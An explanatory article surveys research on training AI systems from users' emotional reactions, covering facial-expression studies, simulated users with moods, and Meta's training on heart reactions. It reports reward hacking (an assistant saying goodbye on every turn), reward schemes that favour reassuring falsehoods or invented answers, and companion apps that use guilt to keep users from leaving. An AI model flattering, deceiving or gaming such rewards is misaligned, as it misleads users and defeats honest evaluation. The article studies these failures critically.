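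For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen and Keltner trained a neural network to label 16 expressions and applied it to six million ordinary videos from 144 countries. Similar expressions accompanied similar occasions in all 12 regions they compared. For example, faces labelled "triumph" often appeared at sporting events. In Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, Barrett welcomed the use of video and context. But she warned that the people who labelled the training clips all came from one country and chose from a list of emotion words, so their own beliefs about faces could have shaped the results. Cowen agreed that the study did not infer feelings, saying "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

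In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) compared facial expressions with reported feelings. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching the same 2,185 videos and asked the viewers what they had felt. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, a company Cowen founded that sells software for measuring expressions.

One viewer's facial expressions correlated only weakly with how a video made people feel on average (0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan). When the researchers averaged the expressions of many viewers, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. The researchers had asked participants to use their faces expressively, so the correlations may be higher than they would be for webcam recordings of people quietly reading a screen.

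These results suggest that emotional reactions could be more useful in bulk than one at a time. Usually only one person reads a given answer, but a reward model can pool reactions to similar answers, as it does with preference labels.

But averaging does not remove consistent differences between groups. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese faces, the correlation was 0.01. After they adjusted for how strongly people in each country tend to show emotion, it rose to 0.67. An assistant trained on unadjusted reactions would learn most from the users with the most expressive faces.

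### The news or the answer

Even if a developer could read an emotion perfectly, its cause would remain uncertain. Suppose a user pastes in a biopsy report showing cancer and asks what it means. If the user becomes sad, the sadness is probably about the diagnosis and has little or nothing to do with how the assistant explained it. A reward that falls when the user is sad would penalise the assistant for answering the question.

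Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of this problem. Suppose sadness averages 0.8 after a blunt explanation of a diagnosis and 0.7 after a considerate one. The diagnosis is the same, so the difference of 0.1 reflects how the assistant delivered it. But a third answer that falsely calls the result probably harmless might lower sadness to 0.2, and the comparison would then rate that answer best by far. Sadness alone cannot distinguish comforting people from hiding the truth, so the reward also has to include a check for factual accuracy.

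Facial expressions are a limited guide to what a user feels. Cowen and colleagues could distinguish 21 kinds of feeling from viewers' reports but only 12 from their faces, and sadness and anger were among those they could not tell apart. A developer watching the user's face might thus confuse grief at the diagnosis with anger at a careless answer. The viewers watched one video at a time, so the researchers knew roughly what they were reacting to, but someone using an assistant may be reacting to the latest answer, an earlier one, or a message from somebody else.

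Written reactions are more informative than a frown because users can say what they are reacting to. A user who writes "That's hard to hear, but thank you for being clear" dislikes the news but appreciates the answer. However, developers depend on users to write such comments, and many close the window instead.

### Feeling good and choosing well

Kahneman, whose work with Tversky inspired KTO, distinguished two meanings of "utility". Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels while it is happening. Decision utility is the weight people give an outcome when they choose, which an observer can infer from their choices. An emotional reaction is at best partial evidence of experienced utility, while a preference label is closer to decision utility.

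People's reactions during an experience can conflict with their later preferences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and three colleagues had participants hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in which the water became slightly warmer but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. The researchers concluded that people had judged each trial largely by its worst moment and its end. A choice based on discomfort recorded during the trials would have favored the shorter one.

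In that experiment, feelings in the moment were a better guide than the choice, but in other cases the choice is better. *Conscious experience and emotion* notes that people appraise how pleasant something is separately from whether it serves their needs, so they can judge a medicine to be good for them regardless of how it tastes. Similarly, a student may choose a demanding tutor but dislike many of the lessons.

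Both guides can also fail together, as when the café owner both enjoys and prefers answer B. Kahneman's full measure of experienced utility would correct the mistake because it adds up feelings over the whole period that a decision affects. A few minutes of irritation with answer A would count for very little against years of running a café at a loss.

### How much information a reaction carries

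A choice among six emoji carries at most log₂(6), or about 2.58 bits, compared with one bit for a preference label. It reaches that maximum only if users choose all six equally often. More importantly, most messages get no reaction at all. If users react to 0.1% of messages, which is about the rate Meta reported for hearts, then whether a reaction occurs carries

−0.001 × log₂(0.001) − 0.999 × log₂(0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits per message

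Users pick an emoji only once in a thousand messages, so their choice of emoji adds at most 0.001 × 2.58, or about 0.003 bits per message. This brings the total to about 0.014 bits per message, so it takes around 70 messages to match one preference label at its most informative.

These calculations count all information, relevant or not. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are good, and users give hearts to 0.12% of the good ones and 0.08% of the bad ones. Hearts still appear on 0.1% of messages, so the presence or absence of a heart carries 0.011 bits per message. But only about 0.00003 of those bits, roughly one part in 400, concern whether the answer was good. The rest reflects chance, mood and how often different people click hearts. A preference label that identifies the better answer 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits about which answer is better, as much information about quality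 as hearts provide over about 6,500 messages.

Unrequested reactions are very cheap, though, because there are no annotators to pay, and a popular assistant handles a great many messages. On the same assumptions, 100 million messages would contain as much information about quality as 15,000 of those preference labels. The extra volume reduces random error but not bias, such as a habit of giving hearts to flattery.

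### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble gives three reasons for concern about such systems, the same weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues examined: they have limited reliability, lack specificity and do not generalise well.

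The prohibition covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines therefore exclude systems that infer emotion from written text, and an emoji click is not biometric data either. Software may also detect a smile or a frown, as long as it does not infer an emotion from it.

For companies that train assistants, it therefore matters who is reacting and where. A company that used AI to read irritation in the faces of its annotators in the EU would appear to break the rule, because annotators are at work. A school that used webcams to detect bored pupils probably would too. The prohibition doesn't cover someone talking to a voice assistant at home, but the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, a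 call centre may analyse the emotions in its customers' voices but not in those of its employees.

In the United States, the limits come mainly from individual states. Since 2025, Illinois has barred licensed therapists from using AI to detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 also requires private companies to get written consent before they collect voiceprints or scans of facial geometry, whatever they intend to infer from them.

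## How can emotional reactions be turned into a training signal?

To turn a lawfully recorded reaction into a reward, a developer has to detect the reaction, convert it into a number or a reaction vector, and decide which answer caused it. The developer then trains the assistant on the result. Early experiments used volunteers who watched a program draw or play a game. Training an assistant takes far more reactions than volunteers can supply, so most recent systems rely on language models as simulated users.

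### From a sigh to a reward

In an invented example, a man asks a voice assistant how to reset his router. The assistant tells him to press a button his router doesn't have, then suggests looking at the back. Finally it correctly describes a pinhole on the underside, and he sighs as he hears it.

The software must pick out the sigh from background noise and tell it apart from a yawn. As with faces, it will miss more reactions from less expressive people.

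Developers then need to convert the sigh into a number. They can choose one by hand, such as −1, which assumes they know what a sigh means. They can also learn the conversion from interactions that they already know went well or badly, but the learned conversion may not work for other people or tasks.

Finding the cause is harder. If all the blame goes to the latest answer, the pinhole answer gets −1, although it was the only correct one. If the blame halves with each step back, the pinhole answer still gets −1, the suggestion to look at the back gets −0.5, and the advice about the missing button gets only −0.25. To do better, developers need a way to work out from the conversation where the man's time was wasted.

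Training then makes the low-scoring answers less likely. Even if every earlier step worked perfectly, the assistant would be learning to prevent sighs, which it can do without fixing routers. For example, it could have prevented the man's sigh by falsely telling him that his provider had an outage and he only needed to wait.

Heart reactions, which Meta used as a reward, are easy to detect and are each tied to a particular message, but developers still have to decide what they mean.

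### Drawings that make people smile

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used webcams to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws animals and everyday objects as a series of pen strokes. Before training, they ran a pilot study in which seven people rated 30 sketches while software measured their facial expressions. Higher ratings went with more contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and with less concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). This gave the researchers some evidence about which expressions to reward.

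For the training data, 28 people viewed 334 sketches. The software compared each person's expressions with their own average, so that naturally cheerful faces did not raise the scores. Sketch RNN represents a sketch as a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained one network to predict the facial reaction from this list, much as a reward model predicts a preference. They trained a second network to adjust the list to improve the predicted reaction.

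The method worked with fewer than 70 sketches per subject. In a double-blind test with 76 people, the new sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the original program's. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended direction, but chance could explain those changes. In a separate test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and chose the new program's 2,843 times (62%) and the original's 1,770 times (38%). These choices are stronger evidence than the emotional reactions because training had not directly targeted them.

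The reactions were noisy. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they saw, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. A sketching program has few ways to exploit such errors because it can only change what it draws. An assistant has more, because it can also tell jokes and pay compliments.

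### Learning from people who are not trying to teach

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, worked out what people's expressions meant without asking them for ratings. Seventeen participants watched a cartoon bus pick up passengers (+6 points) and hit roadblocks (−1) and parked cars (−5). Their pay depended on the bus's score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

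The researchers knew the points for every event, so they could train a network to predict those points from face and head movements. The network only had to learn whether a scowl tended to accompany a lost point, not whether it meant anger. Its input included video from before and after each event, because people may react late or in anticipation.

The task was hard even for humans. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank passengers, roadblocks and parked cars by their value. Their agreement with the true ranking averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only one clearly beat chance.

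The network also beat chance on recordings held out of its training. In a live test with ten new people, the bus used their reactions to estimate each object's value. It scored better than random driving in nine sessions, and in seven its final estimates would lead to the best possible driving. The network also transferred to another task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. Its readings of viewers' faces, pooled across viewers, ranked eight recorded attempts with an agreement of 0.70.

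These viewers had one thing to watch and only a few possible outcomes to react to. Cui and colleagues note that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks, so software would also have to judge whether a reaction was about the machine.

In a larger study, keypresses solved that problem. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum press keys for good and bad moves to train a program to play a version of Super Mario. A network then used two seconds of video around each keypress to predict which key the visitor had pressed. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

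| What visitors experienced | Keypresses guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would also train the program | 70% |
| Saw how relatives' or friends' programs were doing | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

During the visits, only keypresses trained the program, but visitors exaggerated their facial expressions if they believed these counted too. This made the expressions easier to read and also more like a deliberate rating of what the program had done, such as a thumbs up. The program could still learn when Li and colleagues later replayed the sessions with the network's guesses in place of the keypresses. But the keypresses had still marked when a visitor was judging the program, and an assistant watching a face through a webcam would have to detect those moments without them.

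### From faces to conversation

Jaques and several co-authors later moved from drawings to chatbots in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They collected online conversations and rewarded replies when the person showed signs of responding well, such as positive sentiment or laughter. They trained the chatbot on these recordings instead of letting it experiment on people, and penalised it for moving too far from its starting model. In ratings from 80 users, it scored higher than chatbots trained with earlier methods for learning from recorded data. Typed laughter is easier to detect than a smile, but a joke can produce it even when the chatbot hasn't helped.

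Hume AI, the company Cowen founded, made a more ambitious proposal when it launched a voice assistant in 2024. Cowen argued that human ratings were a superficial guide for AI, which should learn from signs of human happiness instead. The company said it had trained the assistant on human reactions to favour expressions of happiness and satisfaction, and described this as a way to align it with users' well-being.

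The claim about well-being comes from the company, while the published evidence concerns the earlier step of measuring emotional reactions. Cowen and colleagues' webcam study found that averaged facial expressions track how people say a video made them feel. The researchers did not train an assistant on those expressions or follow anyone's well-being over time. A satisfied tone of voice would count in favour of the assistant that praised the café plan, even if the café later failed.

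### Guessing the next message

Users also show their reactions in what they write next. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, score an answer by how likely a satisfied next message is. A language model reads the conversation and calculates how likely it would be to write certain messages in the user's place, so the method doesn't need a real user's reply.

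The researchers wrote lists of positive and negative messages about whether the answer was understandable, engaging and faithful to the instructions, with ten of each kind for each quality. "That makes perfect sense!" is on one list and "That makes no sense!" on another. For each quality,

score = average ln P(positive message) − average ln P(negative message)

and the answer's overall score is the average over the three qualities.

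Suppose each list has one message, and after a clear explanation the model gives the positive message a probability of 0.002 and the negative one 0.0001. The score is ln(0.002/0.0001), or about 3.0. After a muddled explanation, the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.0005, for a score of about 0.7. The score is more accurate with both lists than with either alone. Across eight sets of preference labels, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time using both, 57.5% using only negative messages, and 54.7% using only positive ones.

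The Llama model had no extra training for the task, yet its 66.4% accuracy matched that of several reward models trained on large sets of preference labels. The strongest reward model in the comparison, trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues then raised the Llama model's accuracy to 71.0% by training it on 100,000 written comments about answers, which another model had reworded to sound like remarks from a user.

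To train an assistant, the researchers had it write several answers to each prompt, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the assistant on these pairs using DPO, a standard method for learning from preferences, so it learned from the predicted reactions only as pairwise preferences. On a test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, the Llama assistant's win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. A Qwen assistant's win rate fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. It improved, to 34.3%, only when the scoring model had also been trained on the written comments.

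The method makes good use of what language models have already learned about conversation, but it involves no reactions from real users. If the model imitated users well, the method would also reproduce their mistakes. For example, a delighted reply is the likely next message after the answer that calls the café plan thorough and inspiring.

### A simulated user with a mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user whose emotions are tracked throughout the conversation. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user and is given a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, it reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation lasts up to ten exchanges, and the reward is the final emotion score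 divided by 100.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, on 500 scenarios involving emotional struggles, academic stress, conflict with other people and plans for the future. They told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. In one version, it also had to write out its thoughts before replying.

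On separate test scenarios, the average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations ending below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 79.9 on the same test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The trained model lost little of its general ability, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6. In everyday chat it scored 62.1, well below Gemini's 83.3.

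Wang and colleagues also found that praise and attempts to understand the user's deeper feelings became far more common in the replies, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. They describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The change may suit someone who is grieving, but the café owner needs analysis of the problem.

Making the simulated user more reserved produced a worse model. When the user accepted 33% of the assistant's strategies instead of 52%, the trained model scored 66.4 instead of 79.2. Without the written thoughts, the score fell to 19.8. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to find out what works. This is a problem for making simulations more realistic, since many real users are reserved.

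A single final score also fails to show which reply helped. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, tested how much this matters. Their simulated user reports two numbers after every reply, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. Each reply earns its own small reward when the first falls or the second rises. Training keeps the score for the whole conversation and adds to each reply

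15 × (this reply's reward − average reward of the replies in the conversation)

Suppose three replies earn 0.06, 0 and −0.03. The average is 0.01, so the adjustments are 0.75, −0.15 and −0.60. These add up to zero, so they shift credit between replies without changing the conversation's overall score.

This method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means the conversation left the user no better or worse off. Training on the final score alone reached only −4.9. The method assigns credit to each reply without extra work, but it depends on the simulated user blaming the right reply. A simulated user that became annoyed only after hearing the pinhole answer would repeat the mistake in the router example.

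### Comparing reactions to alternative answers

Users may be unhappy about something that no answer could fix. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) deal with this by comparing reactions to different answers at the same point in a conversation. Their system, LUSTER, helps people find places that meet their requirements and make bookings.

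At each turn the system writes several possible answers, and a simulated user reacts to each one with one of seven emotional states, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. Positive reactions count as +1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1. The reward, which the researchers call the emotion advantage, is

(this answer's reaction − average reaction) / standard deviation of the reactions

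Suppose every suitable hotel is full. Three answers get a negative reaction (−1), and a fourth, which offers different dates, gets a neutral one (0). The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the fourth answer about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The assistant therefore learns to offer other dates, even though no answer got a positive reaction. If all the reactions are the same, the system discards them because it can't learn anything from them.

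As with the biopsy report, a false answer could still earn the highest reward, because an assistant that invented a vacancy would outscore all four. Feng and colleagues found signs of this problem when they trained the same Llama model with different rewards and ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each version.

| Reward used in training | Tasks completed | Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | Details missing or invented |
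|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human operators) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding emotion alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. The researchers suggest that an answer with invented or incomplete information can still please the simulated user. The emotion reward does not always reduce task completion, though. With a different starting model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised completion slightly, from 47.5% to 49.8%. Both models completed the most tasks when training rewarded emotion and success together. Training can reward success here because a booking can be checked against the user's requirements, but emotional support and most personal advice lack such a check.

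### Using the reaction to explain what went wrong

A score of −1 shows that an answer failed but not why. In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to keep the explanation. Their method, Reaction Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), first uses GPT-4o to pick out moments in recorded support conversations when a reply made a real difference to the person. This removes many exchanges in which the supporter just says "I'm sorry to hear that".

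For each of these moments, the assistant writes several replies and a simulated user responds to each. A judging model reads all the replies and responses together, ranks them, and writes a critique of each. The ranking becomes an ordinary reward.

The researchers use the critique differently. They show the assistant the simulated user's response to the worst reply, along with the critique, and calculate which words it would have favoured at each point in that reply if it had seen them beforehand. Training then makes the assistant more likely to choose those words when it has seen neither. If the critique was that the person wanted reassurance and got a formula, the assistant should become less likely to begin with the formula.

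The gains were small. On EmoHarbor, a test of emotional support scored from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.10 before training, 2.15 after training on rankings based on experts' criteria, and 2.27 after training with RAPO. A Llama model went from 2.99 to 3.04. GPT-5, without this training, scored 3.83.

The researchers also removed or replaced one part of the Qwen version at a time. Without the critiques, it scored 2.22. Replacing the simulated user's reactions with experts' criteria gave 2.18 overall, but a slightly higher score for improving the person's mood (1.28 against 1.26). This makes it hard to credit the simulated reactions with making people feel better, which was the main argument for using them.

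### Comfort and understanding as separate rewards

Most of the systems so far reduce the user's state to one number. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two, one for emotional relief and one for cognitive growth, meaning progress in seeing the problem differently or planning what to do about it.

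The balance between them depends on how activated the simulated user is. The researchers assume that people are most open to guidance at a moderate level of arousal, and that very agitated or very flat users need comfort first. Each simulated user has a personal curve that turns arousal into two weights, which add up to 1. For each reply, the system, called NeMo, simulates what happens over the next few exchanges and calculates

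reward = emotional weight × emotional change + cognitive weight × cognitive change

Suppose a distressed user's weights are 0.9 for the emotional score and 0.1 for the cognitive score. A reply that improves the emotional score by 20 and the cognitive score by 10 earns 19. A reassuring falsehood that improves the emotional score by 20 but lowers the cognitive score by 10 earns 17, almost as much.

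NeMo therefore weights the two scores equally whenever one rises and the other falls, which gives the falsehood a reward of 5. This reduces how much improvement in one respect can compensate for harm in the other. Bo and colleagues say it prevents such compensation, but the falsehood's reward is still positive. The falsehood could still beat an honest reply that improved understanding by 8 and left the user's mood unchanged, because that reply would earn only 0.8 at the original weights.

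The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with their own simulator and tested it on 100 new simulated people. NeMo scored 88.9 for emotion and 69.3 for cognition, compared with 74.0 and 59.8 for RLVER. A version with fixed equal weights scored 83.9 and 65.1, so adjusting the weights accounted for less than half of the improvement over RLVER. Looking two exchanges ahead worked better than looking one or three ahead.

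NeMo's lead over RLVER also shrank when the test users differed from those in training. Its average across the two scores was 12.2 points higher than RLVER's with the kinds of user seen in training, and 3.5 points higher when the researchers changed the arousal curves. On recorded counselling conversations, NeMo scored 3.11 out of 5 for overall supportive skill, against 2.96 for RLVER and 2.34 for the untrained model.

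### What "verifiable" means

The "V" in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics and code. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution and reject a wrong one, however pleasant it sounds. An emotion score has no known correct value to compare it with. At best, the same language model with the same settings gives the same conversation the same score, along with a written explanation. Another developer could reproduce the score, but this would not show that a person would have felt that way.

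Wang and colleagues argue that such scores are less open to reward hacking than those from a trained reward model, because anyone can read the reasoning behind them. They also showed that the improvement did not come just from longer replies. But the simulated user is a neural network too, and it can give a high score to a reply that real people would not like. It may even give a high score to a reply that would harm the person it simulates.

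Human judgments would be the best evidence that the simulator's score tracks human reactions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. Researchers checked several of the other systems by asking people to judge them directly.

| Work | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
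| Feng and colleagues | Paid users carried out tasks with LUSTER and with a version trained without emotion | 91% against 88% felt they had succeeded; satisfaction 4.22 against 4.05 out of 5 |
| Ye and colleagues | Annotators compared replies from 50 simulated support conversations | RAPO won 46% and lost 32% against the version without user reactions |
| Bo and colleagues | Four annotators compared whole simulated conversations | They preferred NeMo to RLVER on most qualities |
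| Zhu and colleagues | Annotators talked to two models in an assigned scenario and chose the better one, over 4,000 times | The ranking of 15 models correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with the rankings from two simulators |

Reading a conversation is a weaker test than taking part in one, because a reader judges how the other person ought to feel. Only LUSTER's users and EIBench's annotators talked to the models, and they worked through assigned tasks and scenarios rather than their own problems. LUSTER's advantage over the version without emotion is small enough to be due to chance, given about 100 ratings for each. Its real users also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users did, which gave the system less emotion to respond to.

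The correlations from EIBench are the most encouraging result, but they exclude each simulator's scores for its own model. The two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked themselves third and second of the 15 models, each eight places higher than the other simulator ranked it. People also responded to things that the simulators seem to have given less weight. They ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, ahead of models that both simulators ranked higher, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that its use of phrases like "let's figure this out together" may have helped.

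EIBench also includes a group of scenarios in which the user pushes the assistant to cross a boundary it should keep, so the right answer is bound to disappoint. For these, the benchmark sets a realistic target, such as a user who is less frustrated and still willing to talk, and measures progress towards it. Even so, all 15 models left the simulated user worse off on average, and the best version of the newly trained 8-billion-parameter model only broke even, at +0.2. A reward based on mood alone would favor giving in to the user.

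A simulator that ranks existing models sensibly may still be a poor target for training. Zhu and colleagues trained their model with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. When they tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user instead, its score dropped from +22.4 to +16.6. The drop was largest in friendly conversation and emotional support, where the score depends most on judgments of warmth. Much of the improvement carried over to the second simulator, but the 15 models that people ranked did not include the ones trained this way, so those rankings don't show whether people would also rate the trained models higher.

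## What happened when Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions?

Simulated users can only suggest how people would respond to an assistant trained on emotional reactions, but Meta tested one on the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how the company's researchers trained versions of a Llama model to earn heart reactions, then measured how often people using the Meta AI chatbot clicked the heart.

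### Why hearts?

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message and choose a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To assess long-term satisfaction, they looked at retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

The researchers compared retention with the share of messages each user reacted to on the first day, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot that day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages given a heart went with 1.08 times the odds of staying, compared with 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 40% of users normally stay, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises that to about 42%.

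This correlation is modest, and it does not show that clicking hearts causes people to stay. Someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely to click hearts and to come back. Persuading that person to click more hearts might not affect whether they return.

Hearts are also rare, appearing on about 0.1% of messages. They cluster in conversations where people are bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations, or working on personal writing. People often use them to end a conversation warmly.

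### Predicting a heart

The researchers built a dataset of a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% to give the reward model enough hearts to learn from, because at the natural rate it takes about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. They then trained the reward model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the probability that a message would get a heart.

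The label 0 covers every other outcome, from an answer that infuriated the user to an excellent one whose reader never clicks hearts.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. But the two messages usually came from different conversations, so the model could often rank them correctly by detecting a goodbye or a friendly chat, without being able to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt.

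A side experiment suggests that a model can learn to compare answers even when each label covers only one answer. The researchers took a public set of pairwise preferences, kept one answer from each pair and marked it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on the full pairs. But as in the KTO experiments, the labels came from annotators, so they did not reflect the social habits that affect when people click hearts.

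The reward model was very good at forecasting how often users would react with a heart. The researchers had ten Meta models answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's predicted probability of a heart for each one. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when the models went live. Meta could therefore use the reward model to check a new assistant before release. However, none of the ten had learned to raise this score, so the correlation is little evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for an assistant that had.

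The researchers also found two weaknesses. The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would probably not have favoured the answer that caught the error in the café's sales. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

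### The live test

The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators' pairwise preferences, and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

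Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
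| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million messages. Almost all messages still received no reaction, so the test shows very little about how most answers changed for readers.

The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline, which corresponds to annotators choosing the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below it, which corresponds to about 56%.

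Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their average length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the moderate version wished them a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

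### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

Users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). On Meta AI, a satisfied user might say thanks, receive a friendly goodbye and click a heart on it. The user may mean the heart for the whole conversation, but it is recorded as a reaction to the last message. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

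The reward model therefore learned to give farewells high scores. In ordinary conversations, the assistant mostly says goodbye when the user is leaving, so the data contained few reactions to unexpected goodbyes.

Training then encouraged the assistant to write farewells at other times. If only one of its four answers closed the conversation warmly, that answer could rank highest, and the assistant became more likely to write another farewell. A question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps the conversation open, so it was less likely to resemble the messages that had received hearts. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

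In the worst cases, the aggressive version said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Its earlier goodbyes may have made it more likely to say goodbye again. In a separate Meta experiment, Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) removed all emoji from the text that a reward model scored, but their assistant's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer during training. They concluded that models can copy and amplify habits from earlier in a conversation.

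The researchers saw clear reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but use of "bye" also almost tripled in the moderate version. In one of their examples, the moderate version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

The word "bye" itself explains little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version used it in about 20,800 more messages per million than the baseline. If each of those messages had an extra 0.1% chance of a heart, they would have produced about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. The cheerful tone probably accounts for more.

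Ending conversations early could also raise the share of messages that receive hearts without earning any more hearts. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten assistant messages each and produce ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the assistant ended each conversation after eight messages and still got ten hearts, the rate would rise to 0.125%, an increase of 25%. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the general problem that a model can improve its average score by changing which prompts users send. Counting hearts per user as well as per message would help reveal this.

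Training on hearts gives an assistant a reason to end a conversation too soon. Rewarding the length of a conversation can create the opposite problem, and neither measure shows when the user has finished. A company that earns money from time spent in its app has a reason to prolong conversations. When De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, 37% of the replies used tactics such as guilt or a teasing hint to keep the user from leaving.

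### What the test could not measure

Meta's reward model recorded one kind of reaction as either present or absent, so it could not distinguish affection from thanks, or irritation from indifference. The researchers had thumbs-down clicks and had already linked them to lower retention, but they did not train this assistant on them. The study therefore tested a binary label with an emotional meaning and does not show how a reaction vector would have performed.

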